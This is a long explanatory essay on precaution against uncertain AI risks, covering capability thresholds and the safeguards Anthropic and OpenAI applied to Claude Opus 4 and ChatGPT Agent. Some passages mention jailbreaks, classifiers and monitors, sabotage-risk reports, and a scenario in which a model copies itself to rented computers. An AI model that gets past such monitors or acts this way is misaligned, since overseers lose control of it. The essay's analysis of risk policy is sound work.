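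Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose measures that suit many estimates of the risk and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Their 2025 essay on AI as a normal technology favoured resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues called resilience the most neglected defence and said it must become central. They see alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the right goals, as only one defence among many. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want society's safety to depend on every model behaving well or on keeping the best ones in a few hands. They accept that slowing down can buy valuable time.

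People who disagree about the probability of an AI disaster can still agree on resilience. Hospitals that can operate without their computers and laboratories that quickly detect new diseases are worth having whether the threat comes from AI, criminals or bad luck. But humanity cannot recover from extinction, so resilience helps against that danger only if it stops a smaller disaster from growing or denies a hostile AI the means to do harm.

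Requiring a policy to be helpful even if the risk is negligible also excludes too much. A household that applied this test would never buy fire insurance, which pays nothing unless there is a fire. For AI, the test would rule out every measure whose only purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, however cheap the measure and however likely the catastrophe. In effect, it treats the probability of disaster as zero, which is an odd position for people who say that nobody knows the probability. The reader who said that uncertainty can be a reason for or against precaution proposed a fairer test, in which a policy should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high.

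Irving wants a pause in AI development now. He does not claim that his 50% is precise, and says it reflects several unresolved basic disagreements about AI. He expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome, and does not expect the disagreements to be settled before it is too late to change course. According to One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 describes a similar problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which waiting for perfect evidence is not always possible, but acting without enough evidence also has risks.

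In the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving gave a reason to expect the evidence to come late. While people are more intelligent than a model, they can usually tell whether its work is good and correct its mistakes. Once that is no longer true, models will increasingly determine the feedback that developers use to train the next models, so a method that worked before might fail. Irving thinks the companies' plans might succeed, but he sees no compelling evidence that they will.

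This is a better argument than a general appeal to the unknown, because it identifies what would stop people from learning in time. It also makes a pause harder to design. Waiting is valuable only if people learn something while they wait, and if the decisive evidence could come only from superhuman systems, a pause on building them would also prevent people from getting that evidence. Irving's nonprofit, Resolution, is working on neglected approaches to alignment, hoping to find methods that people can trust before they have to rely on them. Anyone who proposes a pause on these grounds needs to say what result from weaker systems would be enough to end it.

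## AI safeguards triggered when a danger cannot be ruled out

Some AI developers already take precautions against dangers that their tests have neither confirmed nor ruled out. The best-documented cases concern biological weapons. Developers worry that a model might help someone with ordinary scientific training make a weapon that only specialists could make before. They therefore promise stronger safeguards for models that reach a set level of ability, called a capability threshold, and test new models against it.

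### Two kinds of test

Anthropic distinguishes "rule-in" tests, meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold, from "rule-out" tests, meant to show that it is still below one. A rule-in test has a high bar and usually requires a slow, expensive trial with human participants. A rule-out test has a lower bar, and a model that scores below it is very probably too weak to be dangerous, but one that scores above it may also be harmless.

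The trigger for safeguards determines who has the burden of proof. If safeguards are required only when tests show a dangerous ability, the people who want safeguards must prove the danger, and the developer can release the model without them in the meantime. If safeguards are required whenever tests fail to rule out the ability, the developer must prove that the model doesn't need them. Anthropic took the second approach in its 2025 policy, which required stronger protections for models that had reached a threshold and for models Anthropic had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" one.

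Suppose that 10 out of 100 new models are dangerous. A rule-in test identifies 60% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. A rule-out test clears 70% of the harmless models and wrongly clears 1% of the dangerous ones. These invented figures give the following results:

| Safeguards begin when | Dangerous models without safeguards | Harmless models with needless safeguards |
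|---|---|---|
| Tests show the danger | 4 | 1.8 |
| Tests fail to exclude it | 0.1 | 27 |

The second trigger puts safeguards on about four more dangerous models, but also on about 25 more harmless ones. It is the better rule if leaving a dangerous model without safeguards is more than about 6.5 times as bad as putting them on a harmless one. If the danger is a weapon that could start a pandemic, the ratio is surely much higher.

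Even safeguards triggered when a danger cannot be ruled out require more than the argument that a model's abilities have no known limit. Someone has to name an ability, explain how it would lead to harm, and find that the model does well on a test that weaker models failed.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had not used before. These were required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 could do this.

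The most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Specialists from Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% without Claude and 63% with Claude Opus 4, or 2.53 times as high.

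Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule the danger out. That was sensible with such small groups, because the ratio would have been 2.86, above the limit, if the people without Claude had averaged 22% instead of 25%.

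The ratio could not have reached the upper limit, because scores cannot exceed 100% and the comparison group scored 25%, which made 4 the highest possible ratio. Anthropic also gave an alternative limit of 0.8 for "raw uplift". If that means the difference between the average scores, it was impossible to reach too, since the difference could not have exceeded 0.75. The ratio could therefore have been low enough to clear the model or too high to clear it, but not high enough to show that the model was dangerous.

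Results from other tests were mixed. On two long virology tasks, where a score below 50% would have counted as safe and one above 80% as dangerous, Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Anthropic's earlier models and far below the 27 that would have caused concern. Deloitte's specialists thought it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but it still made errors that would have stopped many people, and every plan in the trial had critical failures.

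Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how much help in such tests translates into help in the real world. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked exactly how the company had reached its conclusion. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, objected more broadly to relying on capability scores, because a score is one input to an estimate of risk. The estimate also depends on who would try to make a weapon, what they would need besides the model, and how much harm would follow.

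Anthropic decided on the protections before it finished testing. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected to improve them through use.

- **Limits on use.** Separate AI models, called classifiers, watch what users ask and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model so that it ignores its restrictions.
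- **Protection against theft.** More than 100 security controls guard the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. For example, two people must authorise access to the weights, and a limit on the rate at which data can leave Anthropic's systems makes it harder to copy such a large file unnoticed.

The classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions and use what Anthropic called a "moderate" amount of extra computing. Vetted organisations can get exemptions. Like the graded containment biologists adopted in the 1970s, these measures let most work continue. Anthropic said it might remove them if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

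Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, defended the decision in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, saying the company could not be sure of ruling out the risk. Others thought Anthropic was being less strict than it had promised. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that in 2023 the company had committed to defining the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Its published policy in May 2025 did not define ASL-4, though Anthropic said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed that level. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated.

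### ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web, run programs and carry out long tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) classifies it as "High" in biological and chemical capability. A model rates High if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that ChatGPT Agent could do this and was taking a precautionary approach.

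Its reasoning was that earlier models were already close to the threshold and the new one was slightly better. Each improvement might look minor, but enough of them together would take a model past the threshold. This is a good reason not to compare each model only with the one before it. Five successive gains of 15% double an ability, although none of them would look alarming on its own.

The test results showed a modest advance. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that require searching the scientific literature, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. It was no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. Seven outside experts found that it could do days of research in minutes, but that it gave wrong details that could set a fairly experienced person back by months.

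OpenAI also gave quizzes on two biological agents to people with scientific training outside biology. With ChatGPT Agent, the average score rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one quiz and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. Statistical tests for a benefit larger than a level that OpenAI had set in advance as large gave p-values of 0.95 and 0.99, so tests in the opposite direction would have given about 0.05 and 0.01. The study is therefore fairly good evidence against a large benefit. But the participants used the agent with its safeguards on, so the result does not show what the model could do without them.

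OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests, and two automated monitors ran on all its traffic. One picked out conversations about biology, and the other checked whether an answer was safe to show. Staff could ban users who kept asking for dangerous material. Before release, the UK AI Security Institute found seven general-purpose jailbreaks that worked on early versions, and OpenAI fixed them all.

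The safeguards hindered some useful work. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the second monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material, but about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted this because it preferred blocking too much to blocking too little, and it planned a less restricted version for vetted researchers in fields such as biodefence.

Fortune (2025) reported that an OpenAI staff member had publicly said that releasing the agent without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as a model for other developers. *ChatGPT Agent*, a more critical commentary, objected that OpenAI's standard for securing High models was so vague that outsiders could not check whether the company had met it.

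### What happened to the rule

A rule-out trigger becomes harder to operate as models improve. One of the virology tests for Opus 4 had already stopped being useful, because even an older Claude model scored above the human expert average. When models do well on every test, the developer can't rule out the danger for any of them, so every model triggers the safeguards. The developer then has to accept that, find harder tests or change the rule.

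Anthropic faced this problem with a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but wrote that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than the company would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, and had promised similar reports for later models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The doubt led to more study and disclosure, which were much less burdensome than a halt.

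Two weeks later the company rewrote its whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, no longer organises its rules around fixed safety levels. A developer should instead make a "strong argument" that its models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. This keeps the burden of proof on the developer and covers the whole risk, including safeguards, instead of one ability. But this is a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone, because if one company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

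For its own part, Anthropic commits to:

- keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against known kinds of chemical and biological weapons
- publishing a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and whether the benefits justify them
- delaying development if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and cannot yet make a strong argument for safety.

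Anthropic's policy therefore no longer treats "cannot rule out" as an automatic trigger, though the safeguards it triggered in 2025 have become permanent. The policy still applies the same idea to sabotage, where the threshold is met if it is "plausible" that a model could do irreversible damage. The threshold for automated research requires stronger evidence. It applies if Anthropic *determines* that models could replace its research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of progress.

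METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled. Even setting aside METR's somewhat different baseline, this estimate neither establishes a doubling nor rules one out. It would be enough to bring in the stronger measures if they applied whenever a doubling could not be ruled out, but under the present wording the outcome depends on the company's judgement.

Reactions to the rewrite were mixed. Holden Karnofsky, who led it, accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had taken the earlier policy as a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not honour, but warns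 that competitors may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

OpenAI has since applied its precautionary classification more widely. It gave the same reason for treating its GPT-5 reasoning model as High, again without definitive evidence. GPT-5.5 Instant later became the first model in OpenAI's Instant series to be treated as High, in cybersecurity as well as biology. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework instead builds a margin into the tests. Evaluators set an alert threshold below the dangerous level, so that a model triggers the alert before reaching that level. An alert means that the danger may be close, not that anyone has demonstrated it.

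### Proposals for delay

These company rules mostly affect how developers release a model. In 2026, people inside the companies also began to ask for rules on how fast the companies build the next one. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

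Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. In November, his "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" outlined legislation that would require developers of the most advanced models to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

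Risk assessments and outside testing are based on measured abilities, since they are ways of measuring them. The waiting period is only partly based on measurement. Evaluators can measure whether a model is much stronger than the last one, and there is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. But the reason to stop at that point is that nobody knows how far the process will go once each model helps to build the next, so the waiting period also depends on the lack of a known upper limit on capabilities. The open letter relies most heavily on what nobody can yet measure. Its request is also the smallest, because developing the means to slow down doesn't commit anyone to using them.

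METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so a wait of 60 to 90 days is about long enough for one serious outside investigation. It would leave little time to correct any problem the investigators found. Meanwhile, AI would keep improving elsewhere, and the wait would last between half and four-fifths of the time AI's time horizons now take to double.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, according to Axios. The worry has some basis, because compliance can take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. An annual cost of $10 million would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 10% for one that earns $100 million. Established companies also know most about the tests and can influence what counts as passing. The heads of OpenAI, Google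 DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei's call in September, which is consistent with both a shared commercial interest and a shared fear.

The objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Only a company with a much stronger model would have to wait before using it, so that rule would mainly affect the leading companies. Legislators could exempt small developers from the other rules, as Anthropic's own policy recommends. A company's motive is a reason to have someone other than the companies write the tests and judge the results, but it doesn't show whether a danger exists.

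Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, a response to an earlier Amodei essay, made the opposite criticism, that his proposals were far too weak for the dangers he described. He had wanted transparency laws first and binding rules later, while expecting very powerful AI within one or two years. Even California's transparency law had passed almost three years after ChatGPT's release. The November plan partly answers this criticism because it includes binding rules from the start.

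### Tripwires and the capacity to respond

Company thresholds are examples of "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to take certain measures if a model shows a certain ability. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, compare them to tripwires. Nobody has to forecast when a model will reach the threshold, as long as everyone knows in advance what will happen when it does.

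A tripwire helps only if someone can respond to it. Mengesha and colleagues therefore want governments to plan around the abilities they would need, instead of ranking dangers by likelihood. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not allow for people without symptoms spreading the disease, as happened with COVID-19. The assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or seem less likely than one in 100,000 a year.

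Their method has three steps:

1. **Build a library of scenarios.** Planners choose a few yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended, and write a scenario for every combination. Three features give eight scenarios for each type of threat. This forces planners to cover cases that they might not think likely.
2. **Rate what the government could do.** Suppose that an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers. Planners ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to shut the computers down. They rate each possible action by whether it would work in time, whether anything could replace it, and what harm it might do to others.
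3. **Apply a decision rule.** A cautious government might choose actions that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire. Another might pay for actions that matter only in the worst cases.

In a small pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries were the two highest-ranked actions under nearly every rule. If this result holds, governments could start on both before they agree about probabilities or how cautious to be. In some scenarios where people lose control of AI, up to 12 of the 13 actions rated had no substitute, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. These results are very tentative, because the pilot covered only 13 of 65 actions and no more than two people rated each one.

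The method counts how many scenarios an action helps in. This gives every scenario the same weight, so including more scenarios of one kind has a similar effect to giving that kind a higher probability. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this danger, pointing out that 12 of the 15 scenarios in an American plan for national emergencies concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Choosing the features openly makes such a bias easier to see, but the choice still requires judgment.

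Tripwires also need reliable tests. Mengesha and colleagues note that thresholds differ between developers and that nobody can reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. Anthropic, for example, has had difficulty ruling out that a model can automate research. Preparing to respond is useful even when the tests fail, because a government may first learn of a dangerous ability from an accident or an attack.

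### Writing catastrophes and pricing them

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that, with advanced AI, people cannot even list the events that need probabilities. Drug regulators, by comparison, may not know how often a new drug damages the liver, but they know what liver damage is. People also tend to assume that the worst future AI disaster will resemble the worst past one.

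Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed scenarios of possible catastrophes, including their causes and what might stop them. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, would then estimate how likely each scenario is and what losses it would cause. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process as they learned more.

The mathematics comes from insurance. If N catastrophes occur in a period and the losses are Z<sub>1</sub>, Z<sub>2</sub> and so on, the total loss is

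X = Z<sub>1</sub> + Z<sub>2</sub> + … + Z<sub>N</sub>.

In the simplest version, the expected total loss is the expected number of catastrophes multiplied by the average loss from each. An analyst who uses only past events will put the expected loss from an AI catastrophe at zero, because none has happened. If underwriters instead estimate that one imagined scenario has a yearly chance of one in 500 and a loss of $200 billion, and another has a chance of one in 5,000 and a loss of $5 trillion, the expected yearly losses are $0.4 billion and $1 billion, or $1.4 billion together. The true figure may be higher, because nobody has imagined every possible catastrophe, but each new scenario gives people one more to examine.

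The process can also reduce fear. A vague statement that AI might destroy civilisation is hard to assess, but if it is written as a story with ten steps, a sceptic can ask how likely each step is. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, which should make the underwriters less likely to set a higher price just because a story is vivid.

The precedent is a programme in which American insurers estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks. In one exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The instructions specify the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind speed, and insurers estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

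The Atlanta exercise is a good precedent for estimating damage, but its instructions do not require an estimate of how likely the attack is, which is the harder part for AI. Underwriters normally rely on records of similar events. Without such records, their figures may be no better than those of the forecasters who disagreed so widely about extinction. Prices also mean little for the worst outcomes, since nobody would be left to pay or receive a claim. The method is more promising for large disasters that people would survive, such as a long failure of the power grid, where engineers and insurers already know much of what the damage would cost.

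## Whether the argument proves too much

Safeguards and delays have drawbacks, so a useful argument for them must apply to only some technologies. This table compares advanced AI with the earlier cases and with two inventions that hardly anyone now wishes people had held back.

| Case | Mechanism stated | Upper bound found | Harm could spread by itself | Small-scale tests | Cost of precaution | Outcome |
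|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb igniting the air | Yes | Yes, by calculation | Yes | Of parts | A few physicists' time | Air did not burn |
| Colliders | Yes | Yes, weaker for strangelets | Yes | Of parts, plus cosmic rays | Low for a review, high for a ban | No harm |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Reassuring limits, from later tests | Yes | Yes | Seven-month pause, then graded rules | No known harm |
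| Mirror bacteria | Yes | No | Yes | Of parts | Low for the organism, higher for its parts | Nobody has made one |
| Climate sensitivity | Yes | No, but the range narrowed | Partly, through feedbacks | No, but past climates help | High | Warming continues |
| Modified crops | For local harm, not ruin | No | Genes can spread | Yes | High where crops help most | Resistant pests and weeds, no ruin |
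| Advanced AI | Yes, but disputed | No | Perhaps, by copying itself | Partly | Low for testing, very high for a ban | Open |
| Printing press | For unrest, not ruin | No | Ideas can spread | Yes | High | Cheap books, some religious strife |
| Electricity | For shocks and fires | No | Fires can, locally | Yes | High for a ban, low for insulation | Wide use, local accidents |

### The same verdict every time

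In 1942 nobody knew how powerful bombs would become, in 1974 nobody knew what gene splicing might produce, and in 1999 nobody knew how far collider energies would rise. Nobody knows today what mirror biology or AI might produce. Climate warming had no known limit, and in the case of crops, nobody knew how far any damage might reach. In every case the danger seemed to be growing, and at first nobody could rule out a catastrophe. The bare argument therefore supports restraint in all seven cases.

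A bishop in 1480 could have made the same argument about printing. Nobody knew how many books the presses might produce, printers were setting up in one city after another, and heretical books might split Christendom. He would have been partly right, because printed pamphlets helped spread the Reformation, and wars of religion followed. But few people today think rulers should have held printing back until somebody proved it safe.

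An opponent of electric power in the 1880s could have pointed out that generators were growing fast, with no limit in sight, and that the current already killed people. Cities adopted precautions such as insulation and fuses, but these dealt with known ways that wires cause fires and shocks. The case for them did not depend on how powerful generators might become.

An argument for precaution that applies to every technology gives no information about which ones are dangerous. The bishop could have noticed this in 1480 without knowing how printing would turn out, so the objection does not depend on hindsight.

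The verdict is absurd only if the precaution is burdensome. Paying a few scholars to think about the effects of cheap books would have been reasonable. The bare argument therefore gives a reasonable result in all nine cases if it is used only to justify study, though that is a very small demand. If it is used to justify restraint, it implies that the printing press should have been held back.

Even modest restraint becomes expensive when people apply it to everything. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other hazards that are very bad but not catastrophic and up to 90% likely. If there are 20 possible catastrophes and preventing each costs 5% of national income, a society that follows maximin will have nothing left for the other hazards.

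### Pascal's mugging

Unlimited stakes cause a further problem, which Bostrom (2009) illustrates in *Pascal's mugging* and which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had named two years earlier. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. The wallet's contents are worth one happy day to Pascal, and he puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. His expected gain is therefore 100 happy days for giving up one, and because he always maximises expected utility, he hands over the wallet.

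If there is no limit to how much Pascal can value a prize, the mugger's offer works at any probability above zero. Whatever probability p Pascal names, the mugger can promise more than 1/p happy days. Someone who argues that AI capabilities have no known limit can likewise make the threatened disaster larger until even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the mugger's magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it, which makes the argument harder to dismiss.

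Many people who worry about AI answer that the probabilities are not tiny. Irving and Hubinger both put the danger above 10%. Even a 10% chance of extinction means more than 800 million expected deaths among people now alive, so the argument does not depend on counting vast numbers of future people. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such risks to voting. One vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but nobody calls voting a Pascal's mugging. Similarly, one researcher may have little chance of preventing a catastrophe even if the catastrophe is fairly likely.

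Not everyone can give this answer. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They write that most experts who warn of this danger hold that the risk is unclear and cannot be discounted, without claiming that its probability is high. The mugger also offers only a risk above zero. Their case is better than his because they also describe how people might lose control of AI.

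Another defence is to assign lower probabilities to bigger promises. If doubling the prize more than halves Pascal's confidence in it, a bigger prize makes the offer worse. Phillips-Robins notes that some plausible models of belief work this way. For example, an estimate that a policy will save billions of lives is more likely to come from a mistake in the calculation than an estimate that it will save ten.

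Ignoring small probabilities has its own difficulty, which Phillips-Robins illustrates with a series of trades. Most people would give up a certainty of saving one life for a 99.999% chance of saving a million. Each further trade multiplies the chance by 0.99999 and the number of lives by a million. After a million trades, the chance of saving anyone is about one in 22,000, and it keeps falling. Someone who accepts every trade ends up with a gamble that will almost certainly save nobody, while someone who refuses at some point has to say which trade was the first bad one.

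Nobody has a fully satisfying answer to this puzzle. It matters most to someone whose only premise is that AI capabilities have no known limit, because that premise makes the stakes enormous without establishing any probability of harm. It matters much less to someone who has evidence that the risk from AI is a few per cent or more, since ordinary expected utility already supports action at that level.

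### When delay is dangerous too

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids both. We can see the problem by adding a column to the earlier decision table for a possible pandemic that the new technology would stop. Delaying the technology would then leave people defenceless against the pandemic.

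| | Levels off | Grows, controlled | Grows, uncontrolled | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | 100 | −1,000 | 50 |
| Delay | 8 | 60 | −100 | −1,000 |

Maximin used to favour delay, but the options now tie because each has a worst outcome of −1,000. A common way to break such a tie is to compare the next-worst outcomes, which are 10 for proceeding and −100 for delaying, so a rule meant for cautious people now favours proceeding. Minimax regret also changes from favouring delay to favouring proceeding, because the largest regret is now 1,050 for delaying and 900 for proceeding.

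Expected utility still gives an answer, but it needs another probability. Let r be the chance of the pandemic, and let the two harmless states share what remains equally, as before. Delay is then better if the chance of losing control is above roughly

2.3% + 1.1 × r.

That is 3.4% if r is 1%, and 13.5% if r is 10%.

Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they overlook columns like the last one. They dislike losses more than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, and focus on the dangers that come to mind easily.

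The legal scholar Sachs replies that strong precaution does not ignore such trade-offs. In his view, it makes companies research their products' risks and justify them before anyone is harmed. This is a good reason to make developers pay for safety research. But if the research finds serious risks on both sides, somebody still has to compare them.

A better reply is that the dangers of delay need evidence too. An opponent of precaution who writes −1,000 in the bottom row just because nobody can exclude it is also making the bare argument. The pandemic column is easy to defend because pandemics have happened many times, but the claim that this technology would stop one needs support.

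The most commonly cited danger of delaying AI is that a rival country will get ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between a leader and a laggard. If both are confident that superintelligence is possible and neither fears a catastrophe enough to hold back, they race. Moderate doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes a joint pause rational under more conditions, because neither side is sure it can win. An advocate of precaution who turns "we know of no limit" into "there is no limit" may therefore encourage the race she wants to stop.

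Sunstein accepts some forms of precaution. In *Precautions & nature* (2008), he wrote that no reasonable person could object to the weakest versions of the precautionary principle. In his 2024 article he goes further and accepts maximin under conditions much like Gardiner's, chiefly that following the rule sacrifices little. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, even if some of the measures turn out to be unnecessary. He also warns regulators not to forget "miracles", the best outcomes that a restriction might prevent.

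### Unlimited benefits

If nobody knows how capable AI will become, its potential benefits are unknown too. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what people alive today would lose if superintelligence were delayed. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a superintelligence with the right goals could cure disease and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

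In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it they would have 1,400, which is how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%.

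This startling figure comes from the size of the promised benefit. If people would otherwise live 40 more years and success would give them L years, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 40/L. That is 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years, and 99.9% if it gives people 40,000. With no limit on L, any risk short of certainty would be acceptable. The lack of an upper limit therefore proves too much here as well, since it can justify almost any gamble as easily as almost any ban.

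Bostrom does not rest his case on that model. When he lets safety research reduce the risk over time, waiting is often best, typically for less than ten years. The best delay is longest when safety improves fairly slowly. If it improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting usually gains little. For many settings he favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He deliberately leaves future generations out of this analysis. His 2003 work found that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if they count.

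Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks that leaving out future generations is a serious fault, since many living people care about them. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Despite these objections, delay would still harm anyone who would die during it.

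Counting deaths gives a rough idea of the harm from delaying superintelligence. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay saves more of the people now alive than it loses if the delay lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

Whether a delay would achieve this depends on how much safety research accomplishes in the extra time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates what it would take to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a set limit while delaying progress by no more than a year. His scenario uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development proceeds at full speed. If developers first put all their computing power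 into safety research and then resume development, with spare computing power still going to safety, the chance can fall to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, the final model without protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so research has to halve the danger almost six times. At the assumed rate, this takes at least 17 of the 30 months in the schedule. If research were only half as productive, no policy could meet both the limit and the deadline. The case for this kind of delay therefore depends on evidence about safety research, which the lack of a ceiling on capability does not provide.

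### Arguments against precaution

People who dismiss future dangers can also prove too much. In a recent video, the Sweden-based philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi called it baseless to say that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030. She argued that nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would carry out to build a smarter machine, because anyone who knew would already have built one. She concluded that there is no rational basis for concern.

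Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that this argument uses only one fact about superhuman AI, that it does not yet exist. Anyone reasoning this way would have to dismiss every future invention, along with economists' growth forecasts, which assume that technology will improve. They would also have dismissed the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. When Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in 1939, nobody had built one, but the warning had a rational basis.

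Häggström is right that people can have good evidence for a technology before they know how to build it. Still, not knowing how to build it is some reason to doubt a confident *date*, and Hattiangadi was criticising a forecast for 2030. Szilard's idea took almost twelve years to become a bomb. Anyone disputing the date today would do better to examine the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

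Another common argument against precaution is that earlier warnings came to nothing. Alexander answers it in "Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument", an essay released as an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024). In his example, a patient wants to try an experimental drug, and the doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning at 250 and 500 mg, and the patient is fine both times. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that a warning that something "might happen now" is not a failed prediction just because it has not happened yet.

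Suppose the doctor is considering ten increasing doses and thinks each has a 9% chance of being the lowest lethal one, which leaves a 10% chance that all ten are safe.

| Safe doses so far | Chance that a lethal dose lies ahead | Chance that the next dose is lethal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% |
| 5 | 82% | 16% |
| 9 | 47% | 47% |

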